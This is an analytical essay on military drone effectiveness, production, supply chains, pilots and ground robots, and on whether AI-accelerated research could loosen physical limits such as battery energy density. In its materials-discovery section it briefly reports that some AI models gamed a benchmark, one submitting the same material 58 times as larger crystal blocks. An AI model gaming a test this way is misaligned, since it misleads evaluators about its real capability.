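The Emirates had little time to react. Dubai is about 150 km from the Iranian coast, a distance a propeller drone can cover in 50 minutes. But the country is only about a seventh the size of Ukraine, and it had Western missile batteries and modern fighters to protect it.

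Distance helps Israel, since a drone needs more than five hours to fly the roughly 1,000 km from Iran. When Iran launched about 170 drones at Israel in April 2024, Israel said none entered its territory. Israeli, American, British and Jordanian aircraft had hours to intercept them.

### Defence density or drone technology?

The table shows the share of drones that got through in these campaigns. The rows use slightly different measures, since some count arrivals, some count hits, and some count drones that nobody intercepted.

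| Attack | Share that got through | Source |
|---|---|---|
| FP-1, late 2024 | about 70% | Aviation Week |
| FP-1, June 2026 | 10% | Aviation Week |
| Ukrainian drones at well-defended targets, 2025 | 7–10% | RUSI |
| Russian drones and decoys, December 2025 | 19% | Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung |
| Russian jet drones, 1–26 September 2026 | 45% | УНН |
| Russian jet drones, raid reported on 30 September 2026 | 16% | The New Voice of Ukraine |
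| Iranian drones at the Emirates, early 2026 | under 10% | Emirati defence ministry |

Similar drones have had very different success rates, which suggests that drone technology doesn't explain most of the variation. The TB2 did far better against Armenia than against stronger defences elsewhere, and the FP-1's success rate fell to a seventh of its former level even as its range increased. Iran's drones and Russia's propeller Shaheds share a design, but Iran got a smaller proportion through to the Emirates than Russia did to targets in Ukraine.

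Technology matters more when the defence stays the same. In September 2026, jets got through the same Ukrainian defences two to three times as often as propeller drones. That is a large effect, though smaller than the sevenfold change in the FP-1's rate. The number and quality of the defences therefore seem to explain more of the variation than the drones do, and the clearest technical gain came from speed. None of these campaigns allows a similar comparison of drones with and without AI.

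### A success rate goes out of date

In late 2024, at a 70 per cent success rate, 1,000 successful FP-1 strikes would have required about 1,430 drones, costing $71 million. By June 2026, the same number of successful strikes would have required 10,000 drones, costing $500 million.

Extending the trend would also have given a wrong forecast. The success rate fell from 70 to 10 per cent in about 18 months, or 3.3 percentage points a month, and at that pace would have reached zero by September 2026. That month, according to Fire Point, an FP-1 struck a gas facility 3,200 km away. Attackers have a reason to change routes, targets or equipment when the rate falls, and defenders have a reason to buy more interceptors when it is high.

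A forecaster can still use these rates by treating them as conditional on the defence. Someone who forecasts that 10 per cent of drones will arrive should name the targets, the type of drone and the expected defences, and say how the figure would change if the defender ran out of missiles or doubled its interceptor crews. Interceptor stocks and production are therefore worth following as closely as the drones. RUSI found in 2025 that Russia was firing air-defence missiles faster than it could make them, which was a reason to expect Ukrainian success rates to recover somewhat even without a better drone.

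## Factories, operators and procurement

Factory output determines how many interceptors a defender has and how many drones they must face. The first term in the chain of probabilities is the number launched, which depends on production and trained crews and can keep growing after every probability has reached one. Perfect aim and reliability could have raised the hit rate of Jajcay's team from 43 to 100 per cent, a factor of 2.3, whereas Ukrainian drone output rose about 900-fold in three years. Figures like these support the claim that organisation and industry limit autonomous weapons more than physics or algorithms do.

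### Eight barriers in the American armed forces

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, examines what slows the American armed forces in adopting AI. Steckler draws on experience as an Army aviation officer and on interviews in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, industry and universities. The paper sorts the barriers into eight overlapping categories and uses autonomous drones as its case study. For each category, the table gives an example and the effect Steckler expects from a total war against a power such as China.

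| Barrier | Example | Effect of a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | detection software small enough for a drone performs about 30% worse than laboratory versions | money and talent help, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Culture | the Army used drones mainly to support its helicopters | resistance gives way after early setbacks |
| Bureaucracy | a drone programme had to use the services' old contracts | procedures speed up |
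| Politics | Congress stopped the Air Force retiring an old drone | among the first barriers to fall |
| Industry | some Chinese parts have no substitute | output grows, but missing parts and high wages remain |
| Testing | a Navy drone helicopter needed six years from first flight to clearance | tests speed up, with some minimum standard |
| Integration | a warship's captain put off an AI update in 2024 because its use in combat seemed uncertain | stays difficult however urgent the need |
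| Oversight | pilots in Afghanistan waited up to an hour for permission to fire | some steps speed up, but commanders keep the decision |

Steckler calls integration "possibly the most challenging" step, but does not rank the eight from easiest to hardest. Integration means fitting new machines into units that already have their own training, tactics and supply systems. Steckler expects integration, parts of industry and the hardest technical problems to remain obstacles after a major war starts.

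The paper's longest example is the Army's pairing of drones with Apache helicopters. A task force did this in Iraq in 2006, and its commander said that mission success rose from 80 per cent to as much as 95. From 2014 the Army tried to repeat this with the Shadow, an ageing reconnaissance drone. The Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in wind and rain that Apaches could handle, so some units deployed without it. The Army kept the programme until 2025. Steckler blames a culture that rewards persistence and discourages bad news. That explains why the programme lasted so long, but it failed partly because of the drone's own limitations.

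Replicator, a Pentagon programme from 2023, is a clearer case of organisational failure. The Pentagon promised several thousand autonomous systems within two years but had delivered only hundreds by August 2025, mostly Switchblades at roughly $100,000 each. Two officials who worked on the programme blamed bureaucratic hurdles. Yet the Pentagon also gave SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps fifteen employees, a $30 million contract and was flying the company's LUCAS attack drone in combat less than a year later.

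The paper does not measure how much delay each barrier causes, and most of its examples are of failure. Steckler also puts technical problems first, because the other barriers hardly matter until the technology works, and writes that small, cheap drones still need significant breakthroughs in AI models, batteries and computing to become fully autonomous. So the study is better evidence about why the United States is slow to adopt drones that already work than about why fully autonomous ones are rare.

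Ukraine builds far more drones than the United States, even though physics is the same in both countries and American companies design the chips that guide many Ukrainian and Russian drones. Ukraine has cut its approval time for new unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." Ukraine's leaders also resisted FPV drones, and later fibre-optic drones, because they seemed too low-tech, but losing territory changed their minds. Wartime demand drove much of the change, as it did with the armed drones that O'Hanlon underestimated.

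### The 2016 forecast that few states could use drones well

In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?*, Gilli and Gilli (2016) challenged the common assumption that military hardware spreads easily. They argued that advanced weapons require laboratories, test facilities and experience that a country cannot easily borrow from other fields, and that using the weapons requires further organisation and infrastructure. They tested both claims on loitering munitions (one-way attack drones that can wait for a target), reconnaissance drones and unmanned combat aircraft, and found that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt them.

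They defended the argument in The Diplomat (2016), predicting that "only the most advanced and wealthiest countries" would field drones able to affect the global distribution of military power. They wrote that counting a country's drones without looking at its support for them was like counting its trains without asking how much railway it had. They doubted that Turkey, Iran or Russia was catching up quickly.

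All three did better than the article implied. Turkish drones helped Azerbaijan win a war four years later. Iran's Shahed became one of the most widely used long-range drones in the world, and Russia launched more than 4,600 propeller and jet versions in September 2026 alone. SpektreWorks reverse-engineered LUCAS from the Shahed. In another article, Gilli and Gilli expected the United States to "probably stay out in front in the age of robotics warfare". The country may still lead in large, expensive drones, but a Ukrainian company's fibre-optic model came first in the opening phase of the Pentagon's Drone Dominance contest.

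The argument about industry failed for small drones because their makers could borrow from other fields by using parts already made for hobbyists. OSW, a Warsaw think tank, counted 41 new Ukrainian companies in the industry in 2022, 132 in 2023, 183 in 2024 and 107 in the first four months of 2025, and presumably few of them started with a weapons laboratory.

Gilli and Gilli could reply that they meant drones capable of shifting the balance of power between states, and that Ukraine's millions of FPV drones have produced something closer to a stalemate. This defends their conclusion fairly well but their theory less convincingly, because the loitering munitions they studied are closely related to FPV drones. A better defence is that the industrial barrier still exists but now lies mostly in making components, which China dominates.

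Gilli and Gilli's 2016 argument about organisation has held up well. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)* describes how the Ukrainian armed forces, which once had no formal drone specialism, created separate occupations for different types of drone and then a whole branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces. Gilli and Gilli's argument about infrastructure needs more revision. They wrote that most countries could not operate drones much beyond 100 km because they lacked communications satellites. Ukraine now gets a satellite link from a private company, although Russia's loss of Starlink shows how quickly a company can withdraw it.

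### How many drones Ukraine makes and uses

In July 2026 President Zelenskyy said Ukraine was producing 10 million drones a year and set a target of 20 million, according to Struck-Feshchenko's *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (2026). In October the defence ministry said that its procurement agency's drone orders so far in 2026 were 5.5 times those of a year earlier, and its deliveries almost 3.7 times. Powers's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) reports these figures, but its headline overstates them. Deliveries rose by almost 270 per cent, not 370, and the figure covers only one agency, not national production.

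The number of drones that Ukraine uses is much less certain.

| Measure | Drones per day |
|---|---|
| Use in 2025, according to Molloy | over 6,500 |
| Use in 2026, according to Steckler | about 9,000 |
| FPV use in 2026, according to Noahpinion | about 60,000 |
| Output of 10 million a year | about 27,400 |

Ukraine would use only a third of the drones it makes if it used 9,000 a day, and more than twice as many as it makes if it used 60,000. Actual use is probably somewhere in between, since some drones are faulty, used for training or stockpiled, and Zelenskyy's figure may describe factories' capacity rather than their actual output. A forecaster who estimates strikes by multiplying output by a hit rate could therefore easily be wrong by a factor of three.

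Western output is small by comparison. Tollast (2025), in the RUSI research paper *Drones*, puts the combined output of three leading American makers of multirotor drones at about 48,000 a year in July 2025. Ukraine would use that many in five days at the lower of the two rates for 2026. Even the 340,000 drones the Pentagon plans to buy through Drone Dominance would last about 38 days at that rate.

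### Motors, magnets, batteries and fibre

China directly supplied nearly 90 per cent of the drone parts Ukraine imported in early 2024, but only 28 per cent of those imported between January and August 2026, according to customs data in Kullab's Associated Press report *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine’s drone arsenal?* (2026). China's share probably fell by less than this, because many parts recorded as Polish or Czech were very likely made in China. But some of the fall is real. The drone maker Vyriy depended on China for nearly 90 per cent of its components three years ago, and its founder says 70 to 80 per cent now come from Ukraine.

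The remaining Chinese parts are the hardest to replace:

- **Magnets.** Drone motors need strong magnets made with neodymium, a rare-earth metal. China produces about 90 per cent of the world's supply, and an expert told Tollast that magnets from elsewhere would cost ten times as much.
- **Motors.** DroneXL (2026) gives about $70 for a Chinese motor and $150 for a Ukrainian one. These must be large motors or sets of four, since four at $70 would take up more than half the price of a $500 drone.
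- **Batteries.** Ukrainian companies assemble battery packs but import the cells.
- **Thermal sensors.** Europe makes about 600,000 a year, while Ukraine needs an estimated 4 million. An executive at Odd Systems, which develops drone cameras, told Kullab that without Chinese supplies "we are blinded".

An executive at another manufacturer, TAF Industries, estimated that switching entirely to Western parts could raise costs by as much as 60 per cent and cut production by a similar amount. On a fixed budget, a 60 per cent price rise would reduce the number of drones by about 38 per cent. The rest of the fall would have to come from parts being unavailable at any price. More money alone would therefore not solve the problem quickly, consistent with Steckler's view of what would survive the start of a major war.

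European governments seem to accept this. CNA's *Europe's race to arm Ukraine exposes how hard it is to build* (2026) reports that the European Union has granted Ukraine an exemption to buy drone components from China. Russia depends on China even more than Ukraine does, but has less reason to fear that China will cut it off.

Optical fibre is currently in the shortest supply. According to Tollast, Ukrainian buyers told The Economist that Russians had outbid them for Chinese fibre even after the seller had accepted the Ukrainian offer. AI has made the shortage worse, because data centres need large amounts of the same material. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers trigger fiber optic cable shortage, squeezing Ukrainian drone operations* cited a report from BlueBird Tech, a Ukrainian drone company, that prices had risen up to tenfold. The article also reported that Russia had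 secured 37 million miles of cable, or about 60 million km. That is enough for 4 million drones at 15 km each.

If fibre stays this expensive, armies will have a stronger reason to use on-board guidance instead. The AI boom would then have encouraged the use of AI in drones by raising the price of fibre, without improving the drones' software.

### Pilots

Ukraine trained over 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and has more than thirty training centres, according to Steckler. Soldiers told him that an FPV pilot takes about three months to become minimally effective. The US Army's new course for small attack drones lasts three weeks, and the Marine Corps' courses last two to fifteen days. American units may add practice later, but the courses alone are unlikely to produce pilots as capable as Ukraine's.

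The number of pilots does not seem to be Ukraine's tightest limit. If Ukraine uses 9,000 drones a day, the pilots trained in 2025 alone would each use one drone every five or six days. Many of them fly reconnaissance drones, rest between shifts or have been killed or wounded, and crews also wait for weather, targets and free radio channels. Good pilots seem to be much scarcer, since skilled ones hit two to five times as often as average ones, according to CSIS interviews.

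Software can help with this shortage. CSIS reported that soldiers learn to use drones with autonomous features in a day or less. Training 50,000 people for three months takes 12,500 person-years, and training them for a week takes fewer than 1,000. Even if new pilots needed a month to learn about jamming and tactics, the army would gain the equivalent of more than 8,000 extra soldiers for a year.

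The Unmanned Systems Forces provide the most striking evidence for organisation. Радіо Свобода credits them with 35 per cent of hits, though they make up only 2.5 per cent of the armed forces' personnel. By these figures, their average member accounts for about 21 times as many hits as the average soldier elsewhere in the armed forces.

Other Ukrainian figures are roughly consistent with the 35 per cent. Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026) reports the branch's claim that it struck more than 20,000 Russian soldiers in November 2026. That is 29 per cent of the 68,104 Russians whom Ukraine's General Staff counted as killed or wounded that month, according to Militarnyi's *Russian Army Lost a Record 68,000 Troops in November* (2026). Both figures come from the Ukrainian military, and the drone units could have counted a soldier twice if two units hit him.

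Moving more soldiers into the branch would not necessarily multiply hits 21-fold. The other 97.5 per cent include medics, drivers, air-defence crews and the infantry who hold the line so that pilots can work behind it. The branch may also attract the best pilots and receive more drones. A fairer test would compare its crews with drone crews in ordinary brigades that have the same equipment and fly over the same sector.

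### One operator and several drones

Autonomy could also let each operator control more drones. A rough upper limit is

drones per operator = flight time / time that needs the operator's attention

An FPV pilot who flies the whole way can control one drone at a time. Terminal guidance takes over for at most about the last kilometre. On a 10 km flight at constant speed, that frees the pilot for a tenth of the time, which raises the limit to only about 1.1 drones per pilot.

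Longer flights give one crew more scope to operate several drones. If a middle-strike drone flies 150 km and needs its crew only for the last 30, one crew could in theory handle five, provided the drones reach their search areas at different times. An ordinary autopilot can fly the first 120 km. For a crew to handle many more than five, software would have to search for targets too. If a person still had to approve each strike, that step would then limit how many drones the crew could handle.

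Actual practice lags behind even this modest calculation. Steckler found in August 2026 that every unmanned system in Ukraine still needed at least one pilot, and many needed a crew. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company sells guidance modules and would benefit from enthusiasm about autonomy, called the state of swarming "overstated" in January. The largest clearly documented combat swarm had eight drones, and nobody seems to have published how many drones one person controls on an ordinary day. Ukraine also still recruits pilots, which it would have less reason to do if software were already replacing them.

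If each operator could fly more drones, other shortages would soon become apparent. A representative of an American company told Steckler that Ukraine has few of the catapults that launch medium and larger drones, and that each catapult breaks after roughly twenty launches.

### Ground robots

Ukraine's ground robots completed 203,019 supply and evacuation missions between January and November 2026, according to defence ministry figures in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*. The robots carry ammunition, food and water to the front and bring wounded soldiers back.

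| Month in 2026 | Missions |
|---|---|
| January | 7,511 |
| May | 14,059 |
| August | 25,136 |
| November | 31,769 |

The monthly number of missions more than quadrupled, although growth slowed from about 20 per cent a month between May and August to 8 per cent a month after that. Units record each mission in DELTA, Ukraine's battlefield management software, and specialists from Brave1 check the results. The figures also feed into ePoints, which gives units points to spend on equipment. Units therefore have a reason to record missions they might once have left out, so part of the growth could come from better record-keeping. The ministry's figures do not show how many robots failed to arrive.

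UNITED24 Media describes these robots as remotely operated, and Steckler considers the vast majority of unmanned systems in the war far from autonomous. Driving is in some ways harder for software than flying, because the ground is full of craters, mud and debris. Even the robotaxi company Waymo, which has over 500,000 hours of driving data from the areas it serves, uses remote staff to help its cars in difficult situations. A photograph from 12 November shows Ukrainian soldiers helping a robot that had driven onto sand.

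Remote-controlled vehicles spread in Ukraine because Russian drones had made ordinary supply trips so dangerous, and because Ukraine had an organisation that could buy and distribute the vehicles and reward their use. Cheaper parts and better radio links must have helped too. A breakthrough in AI does not explain the spread, since remote-controlled vehicles existed long before this war. A forecaster who followed AI trends and waited for robots that could drive themselves would not have foreseen the more than 200,000 missions these vehicles have carried out.

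A shortage of drivers is not yet a strong reason for Ukraine to automate the robots either. The robots averaged about 1,060 missions a day in November. If each took three hours of a driver's time, about 400 drivers working eight-hour shifts could handle them all. Jamming is probably a better reason, because a robot that loses its link halfway to the front has to finish the trip alone or wait there for someone to collect it.

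## Whether AI-driven research could loosen the physical limits

A physical-limits forecast relies on the batteries, sensors and factories that exist now or that engineers already expect. If AI made research much faster, those values could be out of date within a few years, and the forecast would be wrong even though its physics was right. This is the most serious objection to the method, and it has four steps:

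1. AI does more and more of the work of improving AI, so AI improves faster.
2. The better AI also does research in chemistry, materials and engineering.
3. That research produces better batteries, sensors and machine tools.
4. Factories turn these into weapons soon enough to affect a war.

Aschenbrenner made this argument in 2024. Its conclusion depends on all four steps. Even if each step had an 80 per cent chance of following from the ones before it, there would be only a 41 per cent chance that all four hold.

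### More factories without better drones

Another version of the objection does not depend on new science. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. Such an AI could operate robots, so factories could make their own workers. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, used US government tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017 to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could expand. Its output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included.

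Growth would be slower at first, because the robots and automated factories do not exist yet. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. After that, Binder expects a country with such an economy to build more drones, shells and other arms than any competitor. A two-year lead would quadruple its output relative to a follower's.

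None of this would make a drone fly further. Binder deliberately assumes that technology stays as it is, so the calculation raises only the number of drones launched, not their specific energy or payload. Ukraine has already shown how fast that number can grow without AGI, with a 900-fold rise in three years, or a doubling about every four months. But Ukrainian workshops did it by assembling parts from factories abroad. Ukraine is now short of magnets, battery cells, optical fibre and the machines that make them, whereas Binder's economy would be doubling its output of these too.

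Binder argues that hardware does not hold robots back. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they could not see or think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance. If some tasks resisted automation, people freed from the others could do them. With one task in 20 left to people, production could still grow 20-fold before workers ran short. This argument answers a shortage of labour well, but it is weaker for a shortage of one component, because a table of 402 industries is too coarse to show that a country lacks a particular kind of magnet.

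Everything also depends on AGI arriving, and Binder writes that current systems are not close to it.

### Wonder weapons

Jim Mitre of the American research organisation RAND told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon" that would give its first owner a decisive advantage. His example was a cyberweapon so good at finding weaknesses that a first strike would leave the enemy unable to retaliate with a cyberattack. His testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), draws on a paper he and Joel Predd had published the month before.

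A cyberweapon has no battery or warhead, so it avoids the physical limits on drones. O'Hanlon's list of 29 technologies in 2000 overlooked cyberweapons, and a forecaster who studies only range and payload could make the same mistake. But cyberweapons are weak evidence that AI will loosen the physical limits. Mitre also points out that the ability to adopt a technology has historically mattered more than inventing it first. If so, the American armed forces' slow adoption of drones is a bad sign, however good American AI becomes.

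In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025), a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that wonder weapons would be decisive. He agrees that AGI would be most likely to outperform people in cyberwar, but notes that it would have no reliable way into a computer disconnected from every network. On the battlefield, whatever gives one side an advantage becomes the other side's main target, as with the jammers and nets used against drones in Ukraine. An army with AGI would therefore lose equipment quickly, and how fast it could replace its losses would limit what it achieved.

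Binder would reply that automated factories raise the rate of replacement too. The disagreement is partly about timing. By Binder's figures, a country would have AGI for several years before it had much more industry than it has today. Weisiger's account seems more likely to be right during those years. Once output had doubled two or three times, a rival without automated factories would be in serious trouble, even with good jammers.

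### What has sped up so far

The evidence for faster AI research is strong. The independent evaluator METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the speed-up. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

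Progress in mathematics has been even faster. *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes the results. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had worked for 88 hours and produced a proof related to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A dispute over credit and priority followed immediately. A month later, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Each manuscript took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT's most intensive reasoning mode.

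These results only partly support the second step of the objection. The computer that finds a formal proof can also check it, but confirming that an alloy will survive high temperatures requires physical testing. A proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how air flows around a drone, does not reduce the drone's drag.

Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT and now runs the materials company Periodic Labs, makes this case in the same article. The protein-structure program AlphaFold succeeded because biologists had spent decades collecting structures, and materials science has no equivalent collection of data. Published papers leave out crucial details of how a sample was made, two groups can run the same experiment and get different results, and hardly anyone publishes failures. Fedus concluded that an AI scientist needs a real laboratory, and built one. Periodic's first model,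 released in September 2026, reads X-ray diffraction patterns, which reveal how the atoms in a sample are arranged. It is a tool for speeding up research and is still some way from producing a better battery.

### From a predicted material to a battery

Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* shows that leading AI models struggle to explain how to make the materials they propose. The company asked seven models to find new insulating materials that would carry heat out of computer chips, and to provide a recipe for each one. The models proposed over 500 previously unknown materials that looked stable and useful in simulation, but only one recipe was plausible enough for a reviewer to attempt. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote critically flawed recipes for 81 per cent of its materials.

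Some models also gamed the test. Claude Fable 5 once submitted the same material 58 times by describing ever larger blocks of the same crystal. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested, so the score may already be out of date. Making a thin film for a chip is a different problem from making a battery. Still, the gap between 500 candidates and one recipe is very large. Smit and Garcia (2026), in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery*, also blame scarce data and difficult synthesis, and argue that AI has to be combined with chemists' knowledge.

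Batteries have progressed further. In January 2025, the Boston company SES AI launched cells for drones and robots with a new electrolyte, the liquid that carries charge inside a battery. The company had found the electrolyte with its own AI platform for discovering materials. According to Unmanned Systems Technology (2025), it had begun the computing collaboration behind its search in September 2024. If the electrolyte came out of that work, it went from search to launch in about four months.

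The Asia Business Daily reported in March 2026 that more than 40 customers were testing six materials SES AI had found using AI, and that the company planned to produce them in a joint venture with a Chinese supplier. SES AI's *Introducing Six AI-Discovered Material Breakthroughs Across Multiple Applications* describes all six, including one for drone batteries, as ready for mass production.

SES AI's business is still small. The whole company's revenue was $5.1 million in the second quarter of 2026 (AutoTechInsight, *SES AI reports $5.1 million in Q2 2026 revenue, reaffirms 2026 forecast*). Nam (2026), in *SES AI eyes robotics boom with 'vibe research' tool for battery materials*, reports that the AI platform still costs more than it earns, and that the company's South Korean plant planned to expand from 330,000 drone cells a year to a million. A common FPV battery has six cells, so a million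 cells would supply at most 167,000 drones, less than 2 per cent of the 10 million a year that Ukraine says it makes.

The benefit to drones also depends on what the AI improved. The electrolyte launched in 2025 was meant to reduce gas buildup inside cells and help them work in the cold. Qichao Hu, the company's chief executive, gave Nam the example of a battery that lasts 8,000 charges at minus 20 degrees instead of 6,000. Performance in the cold is valuable in a Ukrainian winter, but extra charges don't help a single-use drone, which discharges its battery once. The drone electrolyte could increase range more, because it is designed for high-silicon cells, and silicon holds roughly ten times as much lithium per gram as the usual graphite.

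A new electrolyte is also relatively easy to bring to market, since a factory can often put it into a cell it already makes. Solid-state batteries, which replace the liquid electrolyte with a solid one, need new production methods. Pasternack reports in *Solid-state batteries have been just around the corner for decades* that they are only now leaving the laboratory, and that two American companies are trying competing ways to manufacture them.

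### How far each limit could move

Research can't move all the limits by the same amount, and some won't move at all.

| Limit | Value now | Best possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Blur from a 5 mm lens, green light, at 500 m | 7 cm | 7 cm |
| Depth at which a 10 kHz radio wave in seawater falls to 37% | 2.5 m | 2.5 m |
| Power to hover, 2 kg drone with 0.2 m² of rotor | more than 124 W | 124 W |
| Share of incoming light that a good monochrome sensor records | over half | 100% |
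| Specific energy of a battery | 220–250 Wh/kg, or 450 in the best cells on sale | about 2,570 Wh/kg for lithium-sulphur |
| Ukrainian drone output | 10 million a year | no fixed ceiling |

AI-driven research cannot change diffraction or the absorption of radio waves by seawater, which depend on the wavelength, the lens and the water. Navies could still find submarines by other means. Good camera sensors already record more than half the photons that reach them, so one that recorded every photon would improve the signal-to-noise ratio in a dark scene by at most about 40 per cent.

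Batteries have far more room. The energy in a kilogram of reacting material is

specific energy = z × F × V / M

where z is the number of electrons that move in each reaction, F the charge on a mole of electrons (96,485 coulombs), V the voltage and M the mass of a mole of the product. When lithium reacts with sulphur, two electrons move at about 2.2 volts and the product weighs 0.046 kg per mole. The result is about 9.2 million joules per kilogram, or 2,570 watt-hours.

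No real cell will reach its theoretical limit, because it also needs a case, metal foil and electrolyte. The limit for ordinary lithium-ion materials is a little under 500 watt-hours per kilogram, and today's cells store about half of that. Chemists therefore can't get much more than a doubling out of these materials, and larger gains need a different chemistry. If lithium-sulphur cells also reached half their theoretical limit, they would store about five times as much energy per kilogram as the ordinary cells now in drones.

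### A battery twice as good

A battery drone's range rises in proportion to its battery's specific energy. The table applies this to the generic multirotor and winged drone, with the same weights and efficiencies as before.

| Specific energy | Multirotor | Winged drone |
|---|---|---|
| 200 Wh/kg | 31 km | 106 km |
| 400 Wh/kg | 62 km | 211 km |
| 1,280 Wh/kg, half the lithium-sulphur ceiling | about 200 km | about 680 km |
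| 2,570 Wh/kg, the ceiling itself | about 400 km | about 1,360 km |

A designer could instead keep the winged drone's range at 106 km and use half the battery's weight for a bigger warhead. The payload would rise from 30 to 45 per cent of take-off weight, but the blast radius would grow by only 14 per cent, because it scales with the cube root of the warhead's weight.

A doubling would matter a great deal for FPV drones and for middle-strike drones like the Hornet. It would hardly affect long-range drones, because they can already run on petrol, and even a perfect lithium-sulphur battery would leave the winged drone short of the 1,900 km it flies on that fuel.

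The energy density of lithium-ion cells has doubled slowly. Sony's first commercial cells, in 1991, stored about 80 watt-hours per kilogram. Reaching 250 took 35 years, an average of one doubling every 21 years. The next doubling would take more than 40 years at the pace of ordinary cells since 2012, or about 12 years at the pace of the best cells on sale.

### Thinking time and testing time

Physics Magazine puts the usual time from designing a new material to selling it at 10 to 20 years. How much AI could shorten this depends on how much of the time goes on work that AI can speed up:

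new time = old time × (r / k + 1 − r)

Here r is the share of the time that AI affects, and k is the factor by which AI speeds up that share. Suppose a material normally takes 15 years.

| Share AI speeds up | Ten times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 10.5 years | 10 years |
| Four fifths | 4.2 years | 3 years |

Making the AI enormously better barely changes the result in either row. The result depends much more on whether AI speeds up a third of the process or most of it. METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic doesn't show which is the case, because AI researchers run most of their experiments on computers.

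Those who expect slow progress point out that a furnace takes just as long to heat whether an AI or a person designed the experiment. Somebody still has to build the pilot line, find out why a tenth of the cells fail, order the machines for a full factory and wait for them to arrive. Even Fedus, who is not a sceptic about AI, considers real experiments essential.

But Fedus also reports that as soon as Periodic's small laboratory was running, its scientists had more data than they could understand and asked for help. Some of what looks like testing time may therefore be thinking time, which AI could shorten. Nam reports Hu's claim that AI agents connected to automated laboratories can cut development "from years to weeks". If that is right, AI would affect nearly all of the research stage, though not factory production.

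Drones may get new materials sooner than cars. A carmaker has to show that a battery will last for years, while an attack drone's battery only has to survive storage and one flight. Ukraine also approves new systems quickly. An army at war could accept an expensive, short-lived cell that no carmaker would buy, if manufacturers could make it by the million.

O'Hanlon's method relies on weapons taking about 20 years to develop, so it would need changing if development times fell to about four years. Forecasters could then learn little about the weapons of 2046 from today's laboratories and would have only the physical limits to work from.

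### Software in place of hardware

People who forecast from AI trends also reply that better AI may not need better hardware. Software has already substituted for better hardware several times, for example in Ukraine's acoustic network and in the armed drones that O'Hanlon underestimated.

Militaries can sometimes work around a physical limit they cannot change. Nobody can reduce the blur from a 5 mm lens, but a drone that flies twice as close sees twice as much detail. Software that lets one crew manage several drones makes it cheaper to send one closer.

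AI could also improve hardware without any new material. In the rough breakdown of the Vyriy 15's record flight, aerodynamics contributed more than battery chemistry. Engineers can simulate airflow around a wing well, print a new part overnight and fly it the next day, so very little of the work has to wait for a laboratory or a factory. AI-driven research is therefore more likely to succeed early with drone shapes than with drone batteries. However, the aerodynamics of small aircraft are well known, and the remaining gains for designs that already have good wings are probably tens of per cent.

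The objection that AI-driven research could loosen the physical limits is most useful to a forecaster when it specifies what AI would improve, because better software can no longer make up for those limits once the step it improves is nearly perfect. Improving guidance and wings by 2030 would take little more than programmers, workshops and test flights. Producing millions of lithium-sulphur drones by then would require a working cell and a factory to make it, and construction of the factory would probably have to start by 2028.
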